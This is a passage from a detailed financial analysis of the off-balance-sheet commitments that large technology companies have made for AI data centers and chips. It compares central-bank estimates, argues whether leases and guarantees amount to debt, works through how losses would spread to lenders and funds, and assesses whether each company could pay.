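The mid-year total also excludes commitments the companies have signed since. Later increases in the hyperscalers' leases and in Nvidia's supply commitments and guarantees would alone raise Cape Fear's $3.18 trillion to about $3.6 trillion. That figure still uses mid-2026 numbers for the other six companies' purchase contracts. Those contracts have probably grown too, though payments for deliveries reduce the amount remaining.

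### The European Central Bank's $4 trillion

On 18 November 2026, five days after the Fed's report, the European Central Bank (ECB) estimated that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments as of the second quarter of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. The ECB counted the same seven companies plus Anthropic, for the same date, so later deals cannot explain the difference from the Fed's $3 trillion.

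Anthropic must account for some of the roughly $0.9 trillion gap, because AI labs sign large contracts for computing power, but it probably doesn't account for the whole gap. The IMF's $1.4 trillion covers the recipients in all 14 deals, and OpenAI has signed many of the largest known contracts.

The ECB's figure is probably also higher because it uses a broader definition. The ECB described its figure as "total" commitments, while the Fed named particular types. Including short-term purchase orders, for example, would raise the ECB's figure noticeably. Alphabet's broader total of $811 billion is about 15% more than the $707.0 billion of longer contracts that Cape Fear used. The same percentage increase at all seven companies would add about $280 billion.

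Including Anthropic also increases the overlap. Amazon and Alphabet supply it with computing power, and Broadcom is also a supplier. If Anthropic agrees to buy computing power from Amazon, and Amazon leases a building and orders chips to provide it, the ECB's total can include all three commitments, while the Fed's would include only the last two.

In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), Vice-President Boris Vujčić wrote that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge." The review's overview also calls AI financing opaque because companies own stakes in one another and have agreed to buy from and finance one another. The ECB's figure is higher than the Fed's but roughly the same in scale. Because the ECB used many of the same company accounts as the Fed, its higher figure is not independent evidence that the Fed undercounted.

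### Whether the commitments grew faster than debt

Barr said the off-balance-sheet commitments had grown faster than the companies' recorded debt. The Fed's chart, which Lichtenberg reproduces, shows both from 2020 to the second quarter of 2026.

The seven companies owed roughly $230 billion in bonds and loans in 2020. By Barr's account, their debt had not yet passed $800 billion in November 2026, so it had grown to at most three and a half times its 2020 level. The off-balance-sheet commitments would have had to be about $880 billion in 2020 to have grown no faster than the debt, but they were almost certainly far lower. Even at the end of 2024, the five hyperscalers had only $231 billion of leases that had not started, and Nvidia's supply commitments were only $50.3 billion in October 2025.

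Figures from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei also suggest that off-balance-sheet liabilities have grown faster than debt. Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants* reports that Nikkei found $1.65 trillion of these liabilities at five large American technology companies, eight times as much as about four years earlier. The companies' reported debt was about $1.35 trillion, so it would have had to start at about $170 billion to grow as fast. If Nikkei's five are the hyperscalers, they include Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft, which together already owed more than that in 2022. Nikkei must define debt more broadly than the Fed, perhaps by including leases, because its figure for five companies is much higher than the Fed's for seven.

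More than $1 trillion of Cape Fear's total, or about a third, comes from increases since October 2025 in the hyperscalers' leases and in Alphabet's and Nvidia's purchase commitments. This is true even allowing for some short-term orders in Alphabet's figure.

The claim is therefore correct, but the comparison exaggerates how far the companies have turned away from borrowing. First, longer leases raise the nominal total even if the tenant takes no more space. At $1 billion a year, a 20-year lease adds $20 billion, twice as much as a ten-year lease on the same building. Second, much of the borrowing takes place at other companies. According to 第一财经's *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026), which summarizes the Fed's report, the debt behind AI infrastructure now includes private loans, structured credit and project finance as well as corporate bonds. If the chart included developers' loans, its bars for debt would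 have risen faster.

### The argument that the commitments are really debt

*The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga et al., 2026), a section of the ECB's review, argues for treating many of these commitments as debt. Lichtenberg quotes the ECB as calling the hyperscalers' promised payments for other companies' data centers and chips "debt-like in economic terms."

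The argument depends on four premises:

1. The company has signed a binding contract and cannot leave without paying.
2. It owes the money even if the building or equipment earns nothing.
3. Someone has lent money on the strength of the promise and will lose it if the company does not pay.
4. A promise like this reduces the company's ability to pay its other creditors just as much as a loan would.

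The first premise is true of most of the leases and of take-or-pay contracts. It is weaker for orders that a buyer can cancel for a fee, and for the unknown share of Microsoft's leases that is conditional. The second premise is true of nearly everything in the total except guarantees, which become due only after a default or a fall in value.

The third premise is strongest for data center leases, because lenders often require a signed lease before they finance the building. Some suppliers also borrow to expand a factory after a customer has reserved its output. Others pay for the expansion with their profits, so their shareholders would bear the loss first.

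Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. A borrower must repay a loan whatever the lender does, but a hyperscaler owes rent only if the developer delivers the building, which the hyperscaler can then use or sublet. If the hyperscaler went bankrupt, it could give up the lease, and American law would limit the landlord's claim for future rent to one year's rent or 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, and never more than three years' rent. On a lease with ten years left at $1 billion a year, the landlord could claim $1.5 billion of the $10 billion in remaining rent, whereas a bondholder could claim the full principal of a bond.

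This protection matters little for Microsoft, which is very unlikely to go bankrupt and so will have to keep paying rent. It matters more for Oracle, which has a weaker credit rating and leases of 15 to 19 years.

The best evidence for the ECB's position is that ASC 842 requires companies to record leases on finished buildings on their balance sheets, evidently because those leases are similar enough to debt. The remaining disagreement is about the months or years before handover, and a lease on a building that will open next month is almost as much of a burden as one on a building that has just opened.

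The ECB warns that if earnings disappoint, the full debt for the AI buildout "would gradually be recognised on balance sheets." Part of that debt will appear there regardless of earnings, because the leases go onto the balance sheet once the buildings open. Disappointing earnings would make those liabilities harder for the companies to meet, and could also force them to record losses on guarantees.

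On balance, the leases are close to debt, and they become more like debt as each building nears completion. Purchase contracts vary: a five-year promise to pay for a factory's output, whether or not the company uses it, is much like a loan to build the factory, while an order for servers due next quarter is an ordinary purchase. Guarantees are more like insurance that the companies have sold, so their expected cost is a better measure of the obligation than the maximum payout.

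### How rating agencies adjust the figures

Rating agencies have dealt with this problem for decades, since airlines and shops also rent much of what they use. Moody's and S&P generally add lease liabilities to a company's reported debt. Fitch treats rent as an operating cost in most industries and leaves leases out of its main measure of debt. Specialists therefore disagree about whether even ordinary leases that have already started should count as debt.

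Leases that have not started are harder to adjust for because the buildings are not yet earning anything. Suppose a company has $100 billion of debt and earns $40 billion a year before rent, interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, so its debt is 2.5 times earnings. It has also signed leases with a present value of $60 billion on buildings that it expects to add $20 billion a year to those earnings. If an agency adds the leases to debt today, the ratio rises to 4.0. Once the buildings open, the ratio falls to about 2.7 if they earn what the company expects, or to 3.2 if they earn half as much.

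A rating agency that ignores the leases until they start will miss a large obligation, but adding them now without the future earnings will make the company look weaker than it probably is. A forecast that includes both avoids this problem, but its result depends on how much demand the agency expects. S&P used such a forecast for Oracle's unstarted leases.

When a company guarantees another's debt, S&P generally adds that debt to the company's own, but it can add a smaller amount if it expects the company to pay less. S&P's method comes closer to measuring expected cost than the Fed's does.

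The agencies usually leave ordinary purchase orders out of debt, but S&P makes an exception for some contracts signed by electric utilities. Utilities often agree to buy power over many years from plants owned by others, and pay a fixed amount to keep the capacity available. S&P discounts these payments to present value and counts a fraction of the result as debt, often 25% or 50%, depending on how reliably the utility can pass the cost on to its customers. A hyperscaler's contract to reserve a supplier's production capacity is similar, except that a hyperscaler has no regulator to approve price increases that would cover the payments. However, a hyperscaler can resell chips or memory more easily than a utility can resell reserved capacity at a power plant.

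### Why the two totals do not add up to $3.8 trillion

The headline of Mark's post puts the seven companies' "AI obligations" at $3.8 trillion, the sum of more than $800 billion of debt and more than $3 trillion of commitments. Mark explains in the post that the commitments figure is a potential maximum and not conventional debt, which is a good reason not to add it to the debt.

The sum counts debt without future interest but rent with interest built in. It also adds commitments from June to debt that Barr expected to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026, which causes some double counting. Suppose a company has an order in June for $10 billion of servers and sells $10 billion of bonds in September to pay for them. The June commitments include the order and the December debt includes the bonds, so the sum shows $20 billion of obligations for a $10 billion purchase. Alphabet alone issued about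 $52 billion of bonds in the first half of 2026, so the effect may not be small.

A more consistent sum would add the hyperscalers' $285 billion of recorded lease liabilities to the $800 billion of debt. It would also include about $720 billion for leases that have not started, at present value, and about $3.5 billion for the guarantees, at the odds used earlier. The total is about $1.8 trillion, or somewhat less if the Fed's debt figure already includes some leases. Counting a quarter to a half of the purchase contracts as debt, as S&P might for a utility, would raise it to between $2.2 trillion and $2.7 trillion. These figures are rough, and the choice of fraction affects them more than any other assumption. They are well below $3.8 trillion but two to three times the debt the companies report.

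## How a fall in demand for AI computing would spread losses

The seven companies' promises turn into losses only if the computing power earns less than they expected. A company that runs short of money then fails to pay the next one, and the loss moves along a series of contracts until it reaches someone who can absorb it. For a typical leased data center, the steps would be:

1. An AI lab's customers spend less than the lab expected. The lab cannot pay for all the computing power it has ordered, or it doesn't renew its contract.
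2. The cloud company that rents the data center loses the lab's payments but still owes rent.
3. If the cloud company also runs out of money, the special purpose vehicle that owns the building has no rent with which to repay its loan.
4. The lender takes over the building and sells it, or rents it to someone else for less.
5. If the lender is a fund or an insurer, its own investors bear whatever it fails to recover.

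A guarantor may have to pay at the third or fourth step, depending on whether it guaranteed the rent or the building's value. In Pike County, Ohio, the chain has one fewer step because OpenAI will be both the AI lab and the tenant.

Losses would stop spreading at the first company that could absorb them. If Microsoft had to pay rent on half-empty data centers, its shareholders would bear the loss through lower profits, but the landlords and their lenders would still be paid in full. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, which have strong credit, had signed about $830 billion, or roughly three-quarters, of the five hyperscalers' $1.09 trillion in leases that had not started by mid-2026. Oracle's $260 billion is less secure, as are the leases of AI labs and smaller cloud companies, which the Fed did not count. Lenders' losses would therefore probably begin with tenants that account for little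 of the $3 trillion.

### A $10 billion data center that loses its tenant

Suppose a special purpose vehicle builds a data center for $10 billion, with $2 billion of equity from its owners and $8 billion of loans. The tenant goes bankrupt. Other companies also have too much computing capacity, so the best offer for the building is $6 billion. The lenders have first claim on the sale money, so the owners lose their whole $2 billion and the lenders lose the other $2 billion. The table leaves out any money the landlord recovers from the bankrupt tenant.

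| | Owners lose | Lenders lose | Guarantor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | $2 billion | $2 billion | – |
| Guarantee of all the debt | $2 billion | $0 | $2 billion |
| Guarantee of the debt, capped at $1.5 billion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

The loss totals $4 billion in every row because a guarantee only changes who bears it. The owners end up with nothing even if the guarantee covers all the debt. If the guarantor had instead promised the owners that the building would be worth $10 billion, it would bear the full $4 billion loss.

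Lenders often divide a loan into layers. Suppose the $8 billion consists of $6 billion of senior debt and $2 billion of junior debt, which is repaid only after the senior debt has been repaid in full. If the building sold for $6 billion and there were no guarantee, the junior lenders would lose their entire $2 billion and the senior lenders would be fully repaid. If it sold for $5 billion, the senior lenders would also lose $1 billion. Junior lenders charge a higher interest rate because they take losses first.

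A fall in demand for AI computing would bankrupt tenants and reduce the value of data centers at the same time, so equity of 20% gives lenders less protection than the percentage suggests. The same equity would protect them well if a tenant's failure had nothing to do with the price of the building. For example, an office landlord who loses a law firm can often rent to an accountant.

### How strong companies lend out their credit

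The Fed pointed out that a company with strong credit can support a weaker project without much immediate change to its own balance sheet. Suppose lenders want 10% interest on the $8 billion because the tenant is a young cloud company. If a hyperscaler guarantees the debt, without lending any money itself, the lenders accept 6.5% and the project saves $280 million a year in interest.

The guarantor would show a liability of about $150 million if it recorded the same 1.9 cents per dollar that Alphabet records for its data center backstops. If the tenant then failed as in the example, the guarantor would lose $2 billion, and someone who had read only its balance sheet would have had little warning.

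Lenders don't treat debt with this support as equal to the strong company's own debt. Lichtenberg reports that the bonds for Meta's Louisiana campus were rated A+, well inside investment grade, but yielded 6.58%, well above the usual rate for companies with that rating in autumn 2025. Economists at the ECB listed several similarities between AI financing and earlier credit booms, including ratings that bond investors may not believe. They also noted that investors were demanding a larger interest premium on hyperscalers' bonds relative to other corporate bonds.

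The cost of insuring hyperscalers' debt has risen too. Investors can insure against a borrower's default by buying a credit default swap, and its yearly price is a rough measure of how risky they think the borrower is. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own and which does research for them, found that these prices had gone up, especially for hyperscalers with lower credit ratings. It attributed the rise to uncertainty about whether the projects will pay off and to the large volume of new bonds. Heavy bond issuance would raise borrowing costs even if nobody expected a default, so the higher prices are only modest evidence that investors fear one.

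### Who owns the riskier loans

Holders of a data center's junior debt lose money soon after its owners do. According to Lichtenberg, the Fed named high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (BDCs) and other private debt vehicles as the holders of the riskier debt. BDCs are American funds that lend mostly to small and mid-sized companies.

These holders would react to a loss differently, mainly because some need cash sooner than others:

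- High-yield bond funds usually let their investors withdraw money on any day. If many leave at once, the manager has to sell bonds, and may start with those that are easiest to sell even if they have nothing to do with AI.
- Life insurers pay claims over decades, so they can usually hold a bond through a slump. But regulators require them to have more capital for bonds with worse ratings, and a wave of downgrades could push them to sell.
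- Some BDCs trade on a stock exchange. Others let investors withdraw only a limited amount each quarter.
- Private credit funds for large institutions typically keep their investors' money for years. They can wait for prices to recover unless they have borrowed from a bank that wants its money back.

Some of these holders were under strain before any slump in AI. According to 樊's summary of the Fed's report, life insurers' leverage was high by historical standards. BDC prices had fallen, investors were taking out more money than they put in, and funds were still limiting withdrawals. These limits keep a fund from having to sell its loans at low prices. But an investor who needs cash and can't get it from a BDC may sell shares or bonds instead, which spreads the pressure to other markets.

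BDCs can also lose money if AI does well. *AI disruption in private credit*, by Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, found that BDCs had lent about $115 billion to software companies, roughly a fifth of all their lending. Generative AI could take customers from those companies, although it had not yet affected the loans. A BDC that lends to both software companies and data centers has a partial hedge, because a disappointment in AI that hurt the data centers might help the software companies. The hedge would fail if a slump made lenders cautious about all risky borrowers. The paper also found that a few large BDCs had lent to a shared pool of borrowers and that the extra interest on their loans had recently fallen, which leaves them less income to cover losses. BDCs had borrowed relatively little themselves, though.

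Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) reports that, according to the BIS, groups of private investment firms and industry companies usually own the data center vehicles, and the hyperscaler typically holds only a minority stake. In the $10 billion example, a hyperscaler with a 20% stake, like Meta's in Louisiana, would lose $400 million of the $2 billion of equity. The other $1.6 billion would fall on the investment firms and the pension funds and other clients whose money they manage.

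### The close to $1 trillion at the largest banks

The Fed's figure of close to $1 trillion for the largest American banks covers borrowers involved in the AI buildout, which EconoTimes lists as large technology firms, data center developers, special purpose entities for advanced computing, private credit vehicles and the utilities involved in financing advanced computing.

Exposure is roughly what the banks could lose if every borrower failed and the banks recovered nothing. Bank supervisors usually count unused credit lines as part of it. As with the guarantees, the expected loss is much smaller.

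If 2% of the $1 trillion defaulted and the banks lost 40 cents on each dollar in default, they would lose $8 billion. In a severe slump, with 15% in default and a loss of 50 cents on the dollar, they would lose $75 billion. These percentages are illustrations, and the real ones depend on how much of the exposure is to borrowers such as Microsoft, which is very unlikely to default, and how much is to vehicles that depend on one financially weak tenant.

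The estimate may also count lending that has little to do with AI. A utility in the group still supplies homes, and a private credit fund may lend mostly to medical clinics and car-parts makers. But the list excludes hedge funds, whose forced selling worried Barr and could hurt the banks that lend to them.

Adding the banks' $1 trillion in exposure to the $3 trillion in commitments would count some of the same money twice. When a bank lends to a vehicle that will repay the loan from a hyperscaler's rent, the loan is included in the banks' exposure and the rent in the hyperscaler's commitments.

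### How a bank's caution can hurt unrelated borrowers

Banks lend to other lenders as well as to projects. Suppose a private credit fund owns $10 billion of loans, financed with $5 billion from its investors and $5 billion from a bank. Its loans include the $2 billion of junior debt in the data center example, and the fund loses all of it. The fund now has $8 billion of loans and still owes the bank $5 billion, so its investors' share falls to $3 billion.

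The bank has lost nothing, but its loan is riskier because the fund now owes about $1.67 for every dollar of its investors' money, up from $1. If the bank insists on the old ratio, the fund must sell $2 billion of its other loans to pay down its debt. Other funds may be selling similar loans at the time, so prices fall, and lenders have less money to lend and charge more for it. A loss on a data center can therefore make borrowing harder for a car-parts maker that has never bought computing power for AI.

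The BIS saw a similar link in banks' credit lines to data center vehicles, which it described as "potentially creating new shock transmission channels." Insurance Journal quotes the BIS as warning that lenders could be exposed to refinancing problems at the vehicles, a change in private credit funds' willingness to lend, and guarantees falling due. A slump makes all of these more likely, so a bank that prepared for each separately could underestimate its total loss.

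Refinancing can cause losses even if the tenant pays on time. If the developer's $8 billion construction loan came due during a slump, new lenders might offer only $6 billion because the building had lost value. The owners would have to find the other $2 billion or let the existing lenders take the building.

The ECB's economists noted that some AI loans last longer than the assets they paid for. A company that borrows $1 billion over ten years for chips that last five still owes about half of the money when it needs to buy new ones. It can repay the rest from the new chips' earnings if demand is strong, but if demand is weak, the lender has a claim on equipment that is worth very little.

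### Circular financing and ordinary supplier credit

Nvidia and the hyperscalers also finance some of the customers whose orders they depend on. Such circular financing differs from ordinary supplier credit, although in both a seller finances its customer. When a mill lets a baker pay for flour 30 days after delivery, for example, the credit covers a single delivery, the baker repays it within weeks from her bread sales, and she could probably have bought the flour without it.

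The circular arrangement is more worrying if the bakery could not make the purchase without the mill's support and the mill's money stays at risk for years. Suppose the mill buys a third of the bakery and guarantees the loan for a second shop, and the baker agrees to buy all her flour from the mill. The mill will report higher sales, but if the new shop fails, the mill will lose a customer, the value of its shares in the bakery and the money it pays on the guarantee. No exact line separates this from generous supplier credit, so analysts have to judge how much a customer would have bought without the supplier's help.

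樊 reports that the Fed found that when a chipmaker guarantees a smaller company's loan for chips, chipmakers or hyperscalers often buy shares in the borrower as well. Puga and five colleagues at the ECB argue that such deals inflate the expected revenue of both the chipmaker and the computing provider, because a firm's reported demand is "partly driven by that firm's own financing decisions." Lichtenberg reports that they also found an effect on profits. Alphabet's and Amazon's "other income" includes gains from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic, which is also their customer. If Anthropic's value fell because its sales disappointed, both companies would have to report losses on their stakes and might also lose cloud computing orders.

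A chipmaker that invests in a customer risks less than the amount it invests. Nvidia's production costs are about a quarter of its revenue, so if it invests $1 billion in a start-up that spends the money on Nvidia chips, making the chips costs it only about $250 million. If the start-up fails, Nvidia writes off $1 billion of shares, but it has already reported about $750 million of profit on the sale before other expenses. A bank that lent the start-up another $1 billion has no such profit to offset its loss. Nvidia's shareholders could still lose far more than $250 million if they had valued the company expecting such sales to continue.

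### How the parts of the Ohio deal could fail together

Nvidia's agreement to support the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio combines the $105 billion guarantee with equipment sales and shares in the developer, SB Energy. Nvidia also owns a stake in OpenAI, according to the ECB's economists.

If demand for OpenAI's products fell after most of the campus had opened and OpenAI stopped paying rent, Nvidia's shares in OpenAI would lose most or all of their value. SB Energy would have no rent to repay any construction loans, so shares in SB Energy, including those Nvidia owns, might also become worthless. Nvidia's guarantee would fall due unless SB Energy found a new tenant or a buyer at a good price. OpenAI would also stop buying new chips for the campus, and SB Energy might never finish the remaining phases. Nvidia would then have less use for the memory and factory capacity it has already ordered.

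At the $95 billion peak in the earlier illustration, Nvidia would owe about $38 billion if a new tenant paid 60% of the old rent. It would also lose sales and take losses on shares. In Ohio, all of these commitments depend on whether OpenAI can pay. If Nvidia had made each one to a different company, one failure would have caused only one of the losses.

Nvidia has some protection besides the terms of the guarantee. A supplier may understand its customers' business better than a bank does, and Nvidia has a strong reason to help find a new tenant that will use its chips. But its knowledge of the business would not help much if few companies wanted more computing capacity.

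### How funding could stop suddenly

In its June 2026 annual report, the BIS linked circular deals to a risk that lenders would withdraw together. In *国际清算银行：AI泡沫与“循环融资”崩塌*, an article for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, 张雅琦 (2026) reports that the BIS also pointed to exit clauses in hyperscalers' long leases.

These clauses let a tenant pass its loss on to the landlord and the lenders, unless the tenant has given a guarantee like Meta's in Louisiana.

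The BIS warned that if returns on AI disappointed investors, a sudden loss of funding could turn the investment boom into a long slump. A company with half-finished data centers is especially vulnerable because it needs new money to complete them before they can earn anything. Suppose a developer has spent $6 billion on a $10 billion data center and its lenders refuse to provide more. It may have to sell the unfinished building for much less than $6 billion, even though the data center might have been profitable once open.

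A slump in construction would also hurt people who own no AI investments. *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 BIS bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, found that AI investment already accounted for a substantial share of economic growth. If companies cut that investment quickly, builders, electricians and equipment makers would lose work even if every lender was repaid.

The January bulletin gave a milder assessment of the financial risks, which it described as moderate. But it noted that share prices had run far ahead of prices in debt markets, meaning that shareholders were much more optimistic than lenders. By June, the BIS thought that if the AI bubble burst, it could hit credit markets about as hard as the 2008 crisis had. The BIS may not have changed its mind by that much, because the bulletin gives its authors' own views and the June statement is about how bad a crash could be,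 not how likely it is. But borrowing had grown between January and June, and so had concern about how companies were arranging it. Eren's October bulletin for the BIS was about those arrangements and their spillovers.

### The argument that hidden risks make a selloff worse

An example supports Barr's argument that a selloff gets worse when investors cannot tell who will bear the losses. Suppose 20 funds each owe $1 billion to short-term lenders. Two of them have made bad loans to data centers and can each repay only half their debt, so the lenders will lose $1 billion in total.

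If the lenders know which two funds are in trouble, they stop lending to those two, and $2 billion of credit disappears. If they do not know, every fund has a 10% chance of being one of the two, and the expected loss on a loan to any of them is 5%. Lenders that earn only 1% more than the safe interest rate will not accept that. They may refuse to renew their loans to any of the 20 funds, and $20 billion of credit disappears. The 18 healthy funds then have to sell assets to repay their lenders, which can turn a $1 billion loss into a much larger one.

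Hedge funds could add to the selling. According to 樊, the Fed found their leverage at its highest since its data began in 2013, much of it in a small number of funds. A fund that has borrowed $9 for every $1 of its investors' money loses half of that dollar when its investments fall 5%, and its lenders may demand repayment long before then.

The BIS also warned that the terms of circular deals are so opaque that a borrower might pledge the same asset to several lenders (Constantin, 2026, *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets*). Suppose a cloud company borrows $700 million from each of two lenders against the same $1 billion of chips, and each lender thinks it has first claim. The company then defaults and the chips sell for $600 million. Each lender would have expected to lose $100 million, but together they lose $800 million. American lenders can register their claims publicly,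 which makes it harder to pledge equipment twice, but claims are difficult to trace through complicated groups of companies.

Opacity can also slow a panic. Private loans rarely trade, so their owners do not see a new price every day and may keep them during a brief scare. Funds that restrict withdrawals also prevent investors from all leaving at once. Barr's argument is therefore stronger for a long or severe slump, when investors have already begun to doubt the reported values, than for a week of falling stock prices.

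Better company accounts would solve only part of the problem. Footnotes already show roughly what the seven companies have promised, but not who has lent money based on those promises or how much those lenders have borrowed themselves. International Banker's *Financing the AI Boom* (2026) reports that creditors are asking for more clarity about this. In June, the BIS warned that much AI funding passes through loosely regulated private credit channels, according to Wu's *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (2026).

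### The ECB's concern about funds

The ECB expects trouble in Europe to come mainly through investors other than banks. In its November review, it said that AI companies' need for outside money is increasingly linking different parts of financial markets. For example, a pension fund might own Nvidia's shares, Oracle's bonds and a stake in a private credit fund that lends to data centers. Disappointing AI revenue would reduce the value of all three.

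When hyperscalers paid for data centers out of their profits, a fall in their share prices hurt mainly their shareholders. *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, reports that the ECB now thinks a correction in technology valuations could spread to credit markets because more of the money for data centers is borrowed. The ECB also warns that rising leverage and withdrawals could leave investment funds short of cash.

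The ECB's foreword says that banks could face spillovers through their strong links with such investors even if they have no material exposure to a fall in AI assets. This is consistent with the Fed's figure of close to $1 trillion, although that figure suggests that banks are more exposed. The ECB is concerned with banks in the euro area, while American banks are natural lenders to American technology companies and developers. The Fed's figure also covers all exposure to certain kinds of borrowers, whereas the ECB was judging how much banks could lose directly if AI assets fell in value.

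European investors have coped well with the borrowing so far. In a letter to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November, the ECB's president, Lagarde (2026), wrote that large bond sales had raised the hyperscalers' own borrowing costs in dollars and euros, but had only small, temporary effects on similar corporate bonds and no significant effect on government bond yields. She expected AI borrowing to grow substantially and involve a broader range of companies. Her evidence shows that the market can absorb more bonds while investors are willing to buy them, but it is little guide to what would happen if a large borrower defaulted.

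### The Bank of England's concern about several shocks at once

In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque." Like the ECB, it thought this made stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another, but it put more weight on the chance that a fall in AI investments would coincide with other problems, such as high government debt and disruption to energy supplies from the conflict in the Middle East.

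AI investment may be making some of those problems worse even while it succeeds. Companies that borrow to build data centers compete for money with governments and other businesses, which may be helping to push up interest rates around the world. Higher rates leave indebted households and governments less able to cope if growth then slows. Lagarde found that hyperscalers' bonds sold in euros had no significant effect on government yields. This seems to contradict the Bank of England, but the Bank was writing about worldwide demand for capital.

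The Bank of England could also draw on recent market swings. Investors had repeatedly changed their minds about AI companies' future earnings since July, and weaknesses the Bank had identified earlier made some market moves larger. Even so, stress did not spread far between markets, and the British financial system held up. The Bank's market contacts suggested that hedge funds had contributed to rising French government bond yields by cutting their borrowing and selling bonds. Barr worried about this kind of forced selling, but French government bonds are a much safer asset than data center debt, and the selling had only limited effects on other markets.

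The central banks agree that circular deals and opaque financing could spread losses, and that lenders outside the banking system are a likely channel for them. They differ mostly in what they measured. The Fed provided the most direct estimates of American companies' commitments and banks' exposure. The ECB focused more on funds and bond investors, and the BIS on what would happen to investment if funding stopped. The Bank of England was the most concerned about losses coinciding with other shocks. A loss that banks and funds could absorb in a calm year might force them to sell assets if energy prices and interest rates were also rising.

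## Whether the commitments threaten the financial system

A slump in AI could cost investors a great deal of money without endangering banks or the wider economy's supply of credit. The case for alarm rests on four claims:

1. Demand for AI computing may fall well short of what the companies have built and ordered.
2. The seven companies could not easily absorb the losses.
3. The remaining losses would fall on lenders with little capital.
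4. Supervisors would notice too late to limit the damage.

If the companies can pay for everything they have promised, the argument that their commitments threaten the financial system mostly fails, because a slump would then hurt mainly their own shareholders. Supervisors who act slowly can make a crisis worse but cannot cause one by themselves.

### How much money AI has to earn

The five hyperscalers' capital expenditure should exceed $800 billion in 2026, and Nvidia expects it to reach $1.3 trillion in 2027. If two-thirds of this money buys equipment that lasts five years and the rest buys buildings and power systems that last 20, the companies would need about $120 billion a year to recover the 2026 spending and another $195 billion a year to recover the 2027 spending. They would need this $315 billion a year after paying for electricity and staff, and it excludes profit and the recovery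 of earlier spending.

The AI labs earn much less than that. OpenAI's finance chief said that its annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, and Anthropic said in April 2026 that its had passed $30 billion. Annualized revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, so it exceeds what a growing company has taken in over the past year. Even if both figures have doubled since, the labs could not cover the $315 billion by themselves, and they have other costs.

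But the hyperscalers don't rely only on the labs for revenue, since they also use the equipment to sell advertising and run ordinary business software. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, has passed $100 billion in yearly revenue, with its fastest growth in four years. OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in 2025, and Anthropic's more than tripled in the first months of 2026. The hyperscalers currently have too little computing power to meet their customers' demand.

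The best evidence of future demand is the cloud industry's backlog of more than $2 trillion, but a large part of it depends on OpenAI. In January 2026, Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog, or roughly $280 billion. OpenAI has also reportedly agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle, which was more than half of Oracle's backlog in November 2025, and $38 billion from Amazon. If most of these contracts are still outstanding, OpenAI alone makes up around 30% of the $2 trillion. The share for all AI labs must be higher, because Anthropic has large contracts too.

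A lab can pay such bills only if its revenue keeps multiplying or investors keep giving it money. The backlog is therefore weaker evidence than one from thousands of profitable companies would be. It shows that the labs expect enormous demand, as the hyperscalers already did.

Demand for computing could also fall short of expectations even if AI succeeds. If new models needed a tenth of the computing for the same task, customers might spend less. Falling prices have usually led people to use more computing, and so far AI has followed that pattern. But data center owners have fixed costs, so they need total spending to rise, not just the number of tasks.

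A shortfall is quite possible, though there is little sign of one yet. The risk is probably greater in the last few years of the decade, when many customer contracts will have ended and most of the new leases will have started.

### Whether the companies could pay

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in before capital expenditure. The table compares each hyperscaler's operating cash flow in fiscal 2025 with the yearly rent on its leases that had not started by mid-2026. The yearly rent is the total rent spread evenly over 15 years, which is only roughly right. For example, Meta's initial lease terms in Louisiana are much shorter.

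| Company | Operating cash flow, fiscal 2025 | Yearly rent over 15 years | Rent as a share of cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $20.8 billion | $17.3 billion | 83% |
| Microsoft | $136.2 billion | $21.9 billion | 16% |
| Meta | $115.8 billion | $18.6 billion | 16% |
| Amazon | $139.5 billion | $9.1 billion | 7% |
| Alphabet | $164.7 billion | $5.7 billion | 3% |

Microsoft could pay this rent even if the new buildings earned nothing. It also has purchase contracts, probably for no more than Nvidia's $279 billion. If they totaled that much and Microsoft paid them evenly through the end of 2030, it would owe suppliers $62 billion a year and landlords $22 billion. The total, $84 billion, is well below its cash flow of $136.2 billion. By the same calculation, Meta would owe about $81 billion a year and Amazon about $71 billion, which they could also pay. All three would have to cut other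 investment sharply, and perhaps their payments to shareholders.

Alphabet's rent is small, but its $707.0 billion of purchase contracts would take about $157 billion a year. Together, these commitments would use nearly all of its annual cash flow at the 2025 level. This isn't a problem while Alphabet wants the equipment, because it planned to spend even more in 2026. In a slump, it would still have to keep buying. If its cash flow fell 20% below the 2025 level, it would be short by about $31 billion a year, or $140 billion by the end of 2030. Alphabet would survive, because it had $126.8 billion of cash and securities at the end of 2025 and could borrow or sell shares, but its shareholders would do poorly for a few years.

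Oracle is the weak company in this group. The rent would take most of its fiscal 2025 cash flow, before any payments for equipment. Oracle held only about $11 billion of cash and securities in May 2025. In February 2026, it announced plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year by borrowing and selling shares.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Oracle because it leaves out revenue from the new data centers. If OpenAI pays about $60 billion a year under its contract, Oracle can cover $17 billion of rent and have money left for equipment. But Oracle's ability to pay then depends on a customer that also needs outside funding. Microsoft did not become dependent in this way when it signed with OpenAI, because it could pay its rent from Office subscriptions.

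The chip company Nvidia has guarantees of $118 billion, equal to about four and a half months of its operating income at the latest rate, though a slump would reduce that income. Broadcom, the other chip company, has guarantees of $29 billion, slightly more than its operating cash flow of $27.5 billion in fiscal 2025. Broadcom would owe the full amount only if every borrower failed and the chips were worth very little.

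Six of the seven companies could therefore probably meet their commitments in a severe slump, though it would hurt Alphabet and Nvidia badly. The claim that the companies could not absorb the losses is true mainly of Oracle, whose leases make up about 8% of Cape Fear's rebuilt total.

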